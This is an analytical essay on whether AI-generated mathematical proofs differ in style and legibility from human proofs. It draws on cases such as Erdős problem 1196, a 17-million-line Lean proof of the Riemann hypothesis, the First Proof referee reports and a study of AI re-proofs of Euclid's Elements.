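The method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) starts with a number and keeps dividing it until only 1 is left, as in 12, 4, 2, 1. Every number in such a chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. If the chain is chosen at random, the probabilities that it passes through each member of a primitive set therefore add up to at most 1. If the chance of passing through a number *a* is very nearly 1/(*a* log *a*), the Erdős sum is at most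 about 1.

Earlier work can be read, in hindsight, as using a chain that always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 always leads to 4, then 2, then 1. GPT-5.4 Pro's chain goes from n to n/q with probability

Λ(q) / log n,

where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. From 12, it divides by 2 with probability 0.28, by 4 with probability 0.28 and by 3 with probability 0.44. These add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The function Λ is standard in number theory, and so is the identity. Alexeev and colleagues point out that an argument using only the largest prime factor would miss the target by a factor of about 1.78, which helps to explain why people got stuck.

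Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao similarly said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that they had collectively taken a slightly wrong turn at move one. The comparison fits well because the first choice in a proof also limits everything that comes after it.

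It was harder to say exactly what the wrong turn was. Castelvecchi and Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) both report that people had approached the problem through probability. The paper suggests nearly the reverse, since the older chain involves no chance and the new one is random. In the discussion thread on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, Tao first wrote that earlier work had moved the problem into a continuous setting. After another participant objected, he wrote instead that earlier arguments had tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new one tracks all its prime factors.

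Lichtman had already been working in a similar direction. His earlier proof also used the second-largest prime factor, and he wrote in the thread that he had long wanted to extend it to the k largest. The extension led to a difficult optimization over a k-dimensional integral, which the new method avoids.

The tool was not new either. In 1966, the year of the conjecture, David Lubell published a short proof about families of sets that uses the same principle, that a chain meets the collection at most once. A general theorem also guarantees that any true bound of this kind can be proved with some random choice of chains. The idea could have been given as a short hint, such as "Try Lubell's method, with all the prime factors."

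Arb Research, a consultancy, ran GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem ten more times and asked it not to search the internet. The model claimed a proof in eight of the runs. In almost all ten it used random chains, which it called the Lubell method in many runs, but it never used the same chain as in the original run. So the model tends to take this general approach, although it may have found the original chain by chance.

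These reruns are unusually good evidence because they show what the model tends to do, not just what it did once. In almost every rerun, the model took a route that specialists had not taken in decades of work. But the specialists had read one another's papers, so their attempts were not independent. Mathematicians who knew Lubell's method but had never seen the literature on primitive sets might have done what the model did, and nobody seems to have tested this.

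### Counterexamples and proofs

Problem 1196 asked for a proof that a statement always holds. In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the most famous AI results up to that summer were mostly examples or counterexamples. He named four such results: counterexamples to the unit distance conjecture and to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, the first "non-sofic" group (an algebraic structure that finite ones cannot approximate), and a new lower bound in Ramsey theory, the study of unavoidable patterns.

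He did not think that language models are especially good at statements of the form "there exists". Many proofs involve searching for something, such as a stronger statement that makes an induction work, and the same theorem can often be stated with or without "there exists". His explanation was that some examples can be found by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works, which suits a system that has very broad knowledge and can keep trying after many failures. He suggested that people still had an advantage where there are too many branches to search and one needs a "nose" for which are promising.

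The observation did not hold for long. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which rules out efficiently computing a certain function of a matrix by additions and multiplications. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month. None of these results is a counterexample. Gowers had written that his post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August.

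His explanation may hold up better than his observation, because a program can also find a proof by trying many known ideas. Gowers proposed a stricter test of whether an AI system produces a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, about large sets of points with no three in a line. The method of that solution was unlike anything he had thought of trying. Specialists would need to trace the key steps of the autumn proofs to judge whether any of them meets that standard, and not all specialists are eager to do so. Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, wrote in the autumn that most people he had talked to were in no rush to read OpenAI's newly released papers.

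### Whether training on human text makes a system less alien

A system that learned mathematics from human writing might have ideas more like people's than one that learned a game by playing against itself. People had already published nearly all the ingredients of both Erdős proofs, which supports this. Castelvecchi wrote in May 2026 that AI systems were still mostly reworking techniques from the literature.

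Go and chess give less support to the idea that learning from human examples makes an AI's choices human-like. AlphaGo played the unusual Move 37 even though it had learned from human games. AlphaZero found the most popular human chess openings without studying human games. When the rules leave only a few good options, very different kinds of training can lead to the same choices. Something similar may happen in mathematics, where only valid arguments count.

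Training on text is also a poor way to learn how people search for proofs because, as Gowers points out, published proofs are tidied up and hide the thinking that led to them. A model can learn from them which results people combine, but very little about which ideas people tried first or when they gave up. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them that way. If a system can try thousands of dead ends and still succeed, this training does little to teach it to avoid them. Gowers suggested penalizing dead ends during training, which might make a model work more like a person.

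A language model's breadth also matters, because it has learned from both discrete geometry and class field theory, and few people know both well. Every idea in a proof can therefore be one that people already had, even if hardly anyone was in a position to combine them. The unit distance proof looks fairly ordinary by the standards of the whole mathematical community, but much stranger by those of any one specialist in discrete geometry.

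Models can also succeed and fail at different things than people do. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, the mathematics professor Vatter describes models that solved problems people need years of study to approach, yet often made mistakes in basic logic. He had seen nothing like it in his students. Models have improved a great deal since, but this unevenness shows that learning from human text did not give those earlier models the same pattern of strengths as people.

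The training-data argument is good evidence about what a proof is made of but weak evidence about how a system chooses what to try. It is also easy to overrate, because language models explain themselves in fluent prose. A game engine gives only a move, so the same degree of strangeness is easier to notice.

### Hindsight and edited text

An idea looks more natural once it has worked. Gowers noticed that experts are often amazed by an AI proof at first, then decide on a closer look that a suitable person would have needed only a small hint to find it. They might decide this because the idea was within easy reach, or only because they now know it.

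Tsimerman warned against calling a finished proof obvious. Even someone who had decided to let the degree grow would have had to choose the size of the primes, the size of the region and how much splitting to demand, and many combinations fail. Knowing that a solution exists is also a hint. After the unit distance result, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's questions, the sum-product conjecture. Smithsonian magazine quotes Bloom, who had already thought about that problem quite a bit, as saying that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

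Readers of the unit distance proof were also judging an edited text. According to a footnote in the *Remarks*, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then refined the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Shankar's praise of the proof as well written is therefore partly praise for its editors. Smithsonian magazine reports that OpenAI released a rewritten proof and a "rewritten summary" of the model's written reasoning, but not the original output. Since the footnote describes changes only to the presentation, the key steps are probably still the model's own, and it is still worth tracing them to the literature. But people may have shaped much of the order, emphasis and motivation, which strongly affect whether an argument seems natural.

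With problem 1196, readers did see the raw output, and Lichtman found it "quite poor". It took an expert to work out the argument, and he and Tao then shortened the proof. Lichtman still thought the argument itself was elegant enough for "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. The same proof might have seemed alien to someone who saw only the raw text but like the work of a gifted person to someone who saw only the short version.

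A fairer test would collect the judgements before hindsight can affect them. Researchers could take a problem that an AI system has just solved, keep the proof secret, and give specialists one hint at a time until they find it. Some hints should lead nowhere, so that specialists can't assume a hint works just because they received it. The researchers would then repeat this with new, unpublished proofs by people, to learn how many hints specialists usually need to find a human idea.

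## Judging whether people can follow a proof

Tracing a proof's ideas to earlier work doesn't show whether people can follow the proof. The raw proof of Erdős problem 1196, for example, relied on a known principle but was hard to read. And a new idea may take only five minutes to explain.

Following a proof also takes more than checking that each step is valid. Four kinds of evidence help to judge whether people can follow a proof:

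- Its length sets a minimum on the reading time but shows little else, because a short proof can leave out what a reader needs.
- Someone who has followed a proof can usually explain in a page or so why it works. If nobody can write such a summary, probably nobody has followed it.
- Specialists who see only the summary can try to rebuild the proof. This catches summaries that sound convincing but skip the hard part.
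- Other people use the method on new problems. This is the strongest evidence, but it can take years, and a sound method may find no second use.

The third test needs a human baseline. As an invented example, suppose three of eight specialists can rebuild a machine's proof from a one-page summary. If two to six of them can do the same for human proofs of similar length, depending on the proof, the machine's proof is within the human range.

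People could apparently follow the unit distance proof, since readers shortened it, strengthened its result and used similar techniques elsewhere. Other AI proofs from 2026 have been much harder to follow.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which help describe how the prime numbers are distributed. Some zeros are at the negative even integers, and the hypothesis states that all the others have real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they worked on it for about six weeks. Alpöge chose the general direction, but he says Claude far surpassed him in the final stages.

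Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Early reports mentioned more than 250,000 pages, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has since called this figure a joke. There is no conventional written explanation of any length. He said he hadn't wanted to attach a sloppy write-up to this problem and didn't think he could produce a readable one.

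The Lean Focused Research Organisation, a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative certified the proof the next day. Members of the two communities checked several things:

1. All the files compile.
2. The theorem at the end is the Riemann hypothesis as mathlib states it. Two independent tools confirmed this, which matters because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.
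3. The proof relies on no extra unproved assumptions.
4. Several separate checkers accept it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. So the hypothesis is proved, but mathematicians can't yet explain why it is true. Terence Tao complained that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and compared the work to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist James Maynard was delighted to see the problem solved but noted that no human fully understands the proof. Alpöge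 admits he doesn't understand all of it either.

The 17 million lines don't by themselves show that the argument is beyond human understanding. In September, Claude translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and the result was 13 million lines long, according to The Indian Express, even though number theorists had understood Wiles's proof for decades. Alpöge calls his own code "full of garbage" and suspects that much of it is unnecessary and that the argument could be made much simpler.

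The missing summary is a more serious problem, because specialists have no short account from which to rebuild the argument, let alone reuse it. But Tao and Maynard were speaking within about two weeks of the announcement, and researchers are now trying to extract shorter explanations from the code. If they succeed, only the original form of the proof will have been unreadable.

### Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP

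OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a conventional paper. The company announced the solution on September 8, after thousands of AI agents had worked in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. A specialist can read the paper's 166 pages, but Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* says it contains little of the explanation mathematicians usually give with a new discovery.

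There is also a Lean proof, but The Indian Express reports that a preprint argues it does not match the argument in the paper. If so, the Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but it doesn't verify the 166 pages, and a reader who gets stuck on a step in the paper can't rely on it to fill in the details.

At least one specialist could follow the paper's general strategy. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with Alpöge on related equations, accused OpenAI of copying an unusual approach that the two had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. Either way, Buckmaster must have recognized the approach to make the accusation. But recognizing a strategy is easier than following 166 pages of details, and his months of work on the same idea gave him an advantage.

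One of the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the statement about computing a certain function of a matrix, is smaller still. It has about 70 pages of prose and 73,000 lines of Lean, while the Riemann proof has more than 200 times as much code. A seminar could work through 70 pages in a term, so this proof is a much better candidate for the other tests than the Riemann proof, but its length doesn't show how it would do on them.

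### Long proofs before AI

People were publishing proofs that hardly anyone could follow long before language models existed. One example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 mathematicians broke the problem into thousands of cases and had a computer check them. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that people were very upset, but says the theorem is now in textbooks. A simpler proof appeared in 1997, but it still needed a computer.

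Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. Referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on it and could not certify all of it. Hales therefore turned to formal proof, and the translation took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

Computers did part of the work in both cases, but proofs by people alone can also be hard to follow. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures, runs to thousands of pages, written by many mathematicians over several decades. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked specialists in formal proof to have a computer check one of his results. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that nobody else knew the area well enough to vouch for the argument. The check took half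 a year and confirmed that the proof was correct.

The Riemann proof may have a human-written counterpart for comparison. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it is correct, specialists could compare how long the two proofs take to understand.

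If a proof is too long or too specialized for most readers, that isn't good evidence that a machine wrote it. A better question is whether someone understands each part. Buzzard describes papers with 20 authors, each of whom understands only their own part. Nobody has gone through all the cases of the four-colour theorem, but each case is small and the reason for checking them is clear. Scholze understood his own proof even though few others could. There may be parts of the Riemann proof that no human understands, which would be unusual for a human proof. However, this describes only the proof's first weeks, and one good reader could still come to understand those parts.

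### What expert readers found in First Proof

The First Proof project gives more systematic evidence about style because it uses problems that people have already solved. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten research questions from their own unpublished work. They encrypted their proofs, each about five pages or less, and released them a week later. An AI system therefore couldn't have found the proofs online, and the mathematicians could compare each AI answer with their own.

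In the team's own tests, the best public models solved two of the ten problems. One proof differed from Joe Kileel's, and he called part of it "somewhat fidgety". Tamara Kolda preferred the other proof to her own because it needed less computation. It contained an insight she had missed but found obvious in hindsight, though she later found the main idea in an existing paper.

OpenAI and Google did better with their own systems. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that OpenAI's model appeared to have solved five of the problems and Google's six.

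One of the questions AI answered correctly was about polynomials and came from Nikhil Srivastava. Orzel's *Beauty Is a Trap?* describes a talk in which Srivastava said the AI's proof left him "repulsed". His own proof makes one large jump, restating the problem in terms of a different kind of object, and the rest then seems inevitable. The AI's proof was a series of valid steps with no overall story, and he reacted to many of them with "Yes, you can do that, but why?" He found another AI proof, probably of problem 1196, more pleasing, so he wasn't objecting to AI proofs in general.

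Mohammed Abouzaid's comments on failed answers to his own question show why such a story has practical value. He thought the errors could be fixed with heavy coordinate calculations, but that these would become extremely burdensome in any generalization. The point of his own proof was to avoid most of that work, so that experts could readily extend it to other cases. A reader of a repaired answer could check the result but would have trouble reusing the method.

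For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran the tests themselves. They gave ten new problems to four AI systems and had 30 specialists review the 39 resulting solutions under random animal names. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the problems. The referees also commented on the writing:

- Solutions tended to handle routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. One solution explained why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1.
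- Two problems came from areas of geometry and topology where mathematicians expect figures, and none of the solutions had any.
- On a problem about lattices, one correct solution followed the same general strategy as the human proof, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", according to a referee.
- Other solutions read well. Referees rated the exposition of one as perhaps slightly better than that of typical human solutions, and a referee called another "the closest facsimile" to a mathematician's own writing.

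The lattice solution is the clearest example of a proof that uses familiar ideas but is hard to read. If the referees had judged only where its ideas came from, they would have called it human-like.

These comments are limited evidence of how AI proofs differ from human ones, because every solution the referees reviewed came from an AI system. The referees didn't know which system had written which solution, but at least one report shows that its referee knew they were all written by AI. When referees called a solution more or less like a mathematician's, they were comparing it with their memory of human papers. The organizers could fix this by mixing in human proofs with the same layout and having the referees grade them all blind. Some human proofs would probably also get complaints about skipped steps.

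In the third round, in October, the organizers had referees score exposition separately from correctness. The best system, an academic team's program called ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, but First Proof (2026) reports that a third of the program's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

The quality of a proof's writing is now a weaker guide to the quality of its mathematics. Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also write badly and emphasize the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal". He was worried about fluent proofs that are wrong. The First Proof reports also show correct proofs with misplaced emphasis.

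### A two-page proof of the same result

A proof may be hard to read because the theorem itself is hard. In one case, a computer scientist tested this by finding another proof. The blog post *Even more on AI and math* describes how its author posed an open problem in 2015 and never received a solution. In 2026 a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it first try to prove the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. After nearly an hour, the model produced a proof of more than seven pages.

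The author worked in this area but couldn't see the intuition behind the model's proof or keep track of all its notation, even though the proof looked well written. The model had continued through complications where, in the author's view, most people would have stopped to look for something simpler. The author decided it would be easier to prove the result from scratch and did so in two pages, or one for a nearly complete sketch. The new proof also established something slightly stronger.

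The theorem did not need the long argument, so most of the difficulty came from the route the model took. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the author already knew which answer to aim for, people find their own proofs easier to remember, and the new proof resembled ones the author had written before. Other specialists could settle the matter by reading the two proofs in random order, without knowing who wrote them, and then trying to rebuild each from memory.

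It is also only one case, and people write roundabout proofs too. The model seems less human in that it lacked a reason to stop. Each extra definition makes an argument harder for a person to hold in their head, which discourages complicated routes. A model that can write page after page in an hour has much less need to simplify, unless its training rewards simplifying, as AlphaProof's did by rewarding shorter proofs.

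### Scoring the quality of proofs

To measure such differences on a larger scale, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, built a test called ProofRank from 382 competition problems at high-school level. Three of its five measures concern how hard an individual proof is to read:

- Conciseness is how little of the text is padding. A strong language model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the logic, and the score is the original number of words divided by the new number. A 700-word proof that shrinks to 200 words scores 3.5, and lower is more concise.
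- Computational ease is how well a proof avoids long calculations and case checks.
- Cognitive simplicity is how easy the argument is to follow, given its techniques and the number of connections a reader has to make.

For the last two, another language model compares two proofs of the same problem and picks the better one. Petrov and colleagues compared two models only on problems that both had solved correctly, because wrong proofs often look simple. They then turned the results into ratings. If one model's rating is d points above another's, it should win a comparison with probability

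1 / (1 + e<sup>−d/400</sup>).

| Model | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 60.7% |

The models differed much more in conciseness than in cognitive simplicity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's conciseness rating is 1,808 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so its proof should be more concise about 99% of the time. Gemini's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, partly because it kept restating its goal and results. In cognitive simplicity, the largest gap between any two of the 13 main models was 242 points, which means the higher-rated model would win only 65% of comparisons. Models that differ greatly in wordiness may therefore use arguments of similar difficulty.

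Wordiness is also easy to change. When Petrov and colleagues strongly urged the models to be brief, the median conciseness rating rose by 1,114 points, but median accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points because the models began to leave out necessary steps. A model's wordiness is therefore partly a default style and not a reliable sign of how it found the proof.

The study also compared the models' methods with those in a collection of human solutions. On average, 24% of a model's correct solutions used a method not in the collection. In geometry, for instance, models often calculated with coordinates or complex numbers. This is not evidence of new mathematics, because the collection was incomplete and 31% of the human solutions had no match among the models' solutions. Still, a reader who knows only the usual human solutions will probably meet an unfamiliar method sometimes.

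ProofRank can't show whether AI proofs are harder to read than human ones, because its ratings compare models only with one another. Rating human solutions in the same way would allow that comparison. The simplicity ratings also come from a language model, so they may not match what a student finds easy to follow. For research mathematics, the First Proof referees' reactions are better evidence, though there are far fewer reactions than ratings.

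### The dispute over understanding

On September 11, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warned that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions new ideas need to develop. More than 7,200 people had signed the letter within five days.

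Scholze had made a similar point when he endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, an earlier collective statement from June. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes his view that the goal of research is "human understanding of mathematics".

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed with much of the letter but not with its ranking of aims. He argued that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He placed himself in the second group and did not want to tell its members that their temperament was wrong. For them, a proof that nobody understands still achieves something because it answers the question.

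Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects people to understand AI proofs some time after they are produced. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI proof, as it did with some human proofs. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too large for any one person to understand fully. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood.

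Nguyen is right that mathematics has coped with illegible proofs before, but the classification of finite simple groups is an imperfect precedent for AI proofs. People wrote that proof, so someone understood each part at the time, whereas there may be no one who understands an AI proof when it first appears. The unit distance proof is better evidence for his view because people understood it quickly, but it was short and famous.

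The main limit may be people's attention. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts at once. The mathematician who wrote the two-page proof fell behind on other work to do it, and doubts that there are enough people to do the same for so many AI proofs. Mathematicians also get little career reward for such work. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who responded to the letter alongside Nguyen, points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of results. He thinks it would be strange to blame machines for producing them efficiently. If departments gave more credit for explaining a known proof, more people could make time for it.

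Part of the dispute has little to do with legibility, because the medallists also value what people learn while searching for a proof. A clear two-page AI proof would take away that search just as surely as 17 million lines of Lean. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared an AI solution to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. When Gowers was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later.

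Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more hopeful. He imagines a library that already contains every possible proof and thinks mathematicians would get to work at once, because their job is to understand things. Readers in such a library would still need to be able to tell which proofs are worth the effort.

Researchers could test the optimists' prediction by counting, after a year, how many of the October manuscripts someone outside OpenAI has summarized and how many contain methods that other people have used. They would need to count the same things in a random sample of papers by humans, since many of those also have few readers.

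## Comparing which results a proof cites

Readers' reactions to a proof are hard to combine. The earlier results that a proof cites are easier to count, and the counts can be compared across hundreds of theorems. Euclid's *Elements*, from around 300 BC, suits this comparison because it derives 465 theorems, called propositions, from a small set of foundations. These are five postulates about geometry (for example, that a straight line can join any two points), five common notions (for example, that the whole is greater than the part) and 132 definitions. Each proof may use only the foundations and earlier propositions.

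In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language models re-prove all 465 propositions and compared their citations with those in a standard English edition. They concluded that AI has its own style, "building from the ground up", because the models rely on foundations where the human text cites later theorems. The difference in citations is real, but some of it may come from how editors and models record the results they use, and the study doesn't measure how much people differ from one another.

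### How the models re-proved Euclid

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Opus went through all of the *Elements* three times and the others once. For each proposition, a separate copy of the model received the statement and a list of the foundations and earlier propositions, all of which it could cite. It did not see Euclid's proof or any other attempt. It wrote a step-by-step proof and listed every element it had used.

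The human baseline was Thomas Heath's English translation, using the references listed for each proof in Wolfram Research's dataset *Structure of Euclid's Elements* (2020). The models' training data almost certainly included Euclid's proofs, since the *Elements* has had more than a thousand editions, according to *The Empirical Metamathematics of Euclid and Beyond*. A match with Heath's citations could therefore come from memorization.

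Another AI system then compared each proof with Heath's and put it in one of four classes:

- **Perfect match:** it cites exactly the same items.
- **Granularity difference:** it follows the same line of argument but cites it in more or less detail, for example by naming a postulate that Heath leaves unstated.
- **Path difference:** it is valid but takes a different route.
- **Error:** it contains a logical flaw.

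The AI judge distinguished a granularity difference from a path difference by checking whether both proofs passed through the same key intermediate conclusions. All proofs with a path difference were also checked for geometric contradictions, such as steps that put the same point in incompatible places.

Two of the researchers reviewed the 29 Opus proofs that the system had marked as wrong, and confirmed that 26 were wrong. In the other three, Heath's proof covered more than the proposition required, and the judge had marked Opus wrong for leaving out the extra part. Opus then tried the 26 again with a summary of each error and got them all right.

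The two researchers also read 18 of the 371 Opus proofs with a path difference. They agreed with every classification but considered four borderline. Finding no errors in 18 proofs is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. Li and colleagues describe no similar check on the granularity class, which is the largest, or on the proofs by Fable and GPT-6 Astra.

### Measuring the overlap

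Li and colleagues measured how similar two lists of citations are with the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

For example, Euclid's Proposition 1.6 states that a triangle with equal angles at B and C has equal sides AB and AC. Euclid supposes that AB is longer and cuts off from it a piece DB equal to AC. The triangles DBC and ACB are then congruent, so the smaller triangle equals the larger, which is absurd. In the edition that Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, this proof cites Propositions 1.3 and 1.4 and Common Notion 5.

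Suppose a model gives the same argument but also cites Postulate 1, for the line from D to C, and Common Notion 1. The lists share three of the five items cited, so J is 0.6. If the editor had not cited Common Notion 5, J would be 2/5, or 0.4, although neither argument would have changed.

Across the 465 propositions, the average similarity was about 0.68 between two Opus runs and about 0.37 between Opus and Heath. Different models were also generally more similar to one another than to Heath.

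Part of that gap arises because Opus's proofs have more citations. Heath's proofs have 1,889 citations in total, or about 4.1 each, and Opus's have about 3,575, or 7.7 each. Even if a typical Opus proof cited everything Heath does, the similarity would be only 4.1 / 7.7, or 0.53.

The same averages give a rough idea of how many citations the proofs share. For lists of 4.1 and 7.7 citations, a similarity of 0.37 means about 3.2 shared citations, or more than three quarters of Heath's list. For two lists of 7.7, a similarity of 0.68 means about 6.2 shared citations, or about four fifths of each list. These are estimates, because an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages. But they suggest that Opus usually cites most of what Heath cites and adds several more citations, which it repeats from run to run.

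### What the models add

Most of the added citations are to definitions, postulates and common notions. These make up about 40% of Opus's citations, compared with 13% of Heath's. Fable's share is about the same as Opus's, and GPT-6 Astra's is higher.

| Model | Perfect match | Granularity difference | Path difference | Citations to foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (average of three runs) | 4.6% | 68.2% | 27.2% | about 40% |
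| Fable 5.1 | 6.0% | 86.7% | 7.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.9% | 63.4% | 34.6% | 47.5% |

Li and colleagues describe the models as building on foundations "rather than directly citing later, more established results". Over whole proofs, though, the models cite foundations in addition to theorems. Opus cites about 4.6 theorems per proof, compared with about 3.5 for Heath. Theorems make up a smaller share of Opus's citations because it also cites about 3.1 foundations per proof, compared with about 0.5 for Heath.

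The models cite results from further back than Heath does. Li and colleagues measured the distance of a citation by counting propositions. For example, Proposition 4.4 is 25 places after Proposition 3.16, because Book 3 has 37 propositions. The median distance was 61 places for Opus and 38 for Heath, and the means were 111.2 and 86.3. The postulates and common notions are counted as being at the very beginning, so citing them often would raise these figures. But the models' distances were also longer when Li and colleagues counted only citations from one theorem to another.

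The claim about building from the ground up fits best where the two proofs take different routes. In those cases, Li and colleagues found that an average of 47% of the items cited by Opus but not by Heath were upstream of Heath's citations, meaning that Heath's proof relied on them indirectly. For example, where Heath cites a theorem, Opus may cite the definition and the earlier theorem from which it follows. The researchers don't say how much overlap random citations would produce, but it would not be zero, because many results depend on the foundational ones.

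They also found that Opus's extra citations were more often connected with one another. In 77% of cases at least one of them cited another, compared with 30% for the items that only Heath cited. But the connections in each set were counted from its own author's citations, and Opus cites nearly twice as much as Heath overall, so some of those connections would appear anyway.

Li and colleagues suggest that working from foundations may help explain why AI proofs are long and dwell on details. Their figures give this little support. GPT-6 Astra relied on foundations the most, but its proofs averaged 375 words, not much more than Heath's 314, while Fable's averaged 702. The study also didn't test the proofs on readers, so it can't show whether such proofs are harder to follow.

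### Harder propositions and different prompts

Opus and GPT-6 Astra took a different path from Heath's more often on harder propositions. For Opus, the share of path differences rose from 10% where Heath's proof was shortest to 69% where it was longest. It also rose with the number of items Heath cited and the number of results available to cite. GPT-6 Astra showed the same trends. Fable did not, but its 34 path differences were too few to show a reliable trend.

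Longer proofs have more points where a prover can take a different route, and by the last book there are hundreds of theorems to cite. People's proofs of these propositions would probably differ more too, so the trend alone is not evidence that a machine wrote the proofs.

Li and colleagues then tried four different prompts on GPT-6 Astra. One told it to prefer established propositions to foundations. This changed its similarity to Heath by a negligible amount, about 0.05 standard deviations. Another approach replaced the list in the prompt with an external table where the model could look up the statements of theorems from earlier books. That raised the similarity by about 0.2 standard deviations, but 42% to 48% of citations were still to foundations.

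The second result suggests that the main experiment may have made the wording of definitions easier to consult than the wording of earlier theorems, which would favour citing definitions. Since better access made so little difference, unequal access can't explain most of the gap. The prompt tests are good evidence that the habit is hard to change, at least in GPT-6 Astra. They are weaker evidence about its cause, because a model can follow an instruction to use established theorems and still list every definition it relied on.

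### Proposition 5.18

In Li and colleagues' most striking example, Proposition 5.18, the human and AI proofs have no citation in common. In modern notation, the proposition says that if a : b = c : d, then (a + b) : b = (c + d) : d. For instance, 2 : 3 = 4 : 6, so 5 : 3 = 10 : 6. Euclid could not prove this by adding 1 to two equal fractions, because his ratios were between magnitudes such as lengths and areas, and these ratios need not equal ratios of whole numbers.

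The proof in Heath's text, which Clay Mathematics Institute's *Book V, Proposition 18* reproduces, is by contradiction. Let w be the whole c + d. Suppose w has the required ratio not to d but to some smaller magnitude g, so that (a + b) : b = w : g.

1. By Proposition 5.17, we can subtract the second term from the first on both sides, so a : b = (w − g) : g.
2. We also know that a : b = c : d. By Proposition 5.11, two ratios that equal a third are equal to each other, so (w − g) : g = c : d.
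3. Since g is smaller than d, w − g is larger than c. By Proposition 5.14, g must then be larger than d, which is a contradiction.

The same argument rules out a g larger than d.

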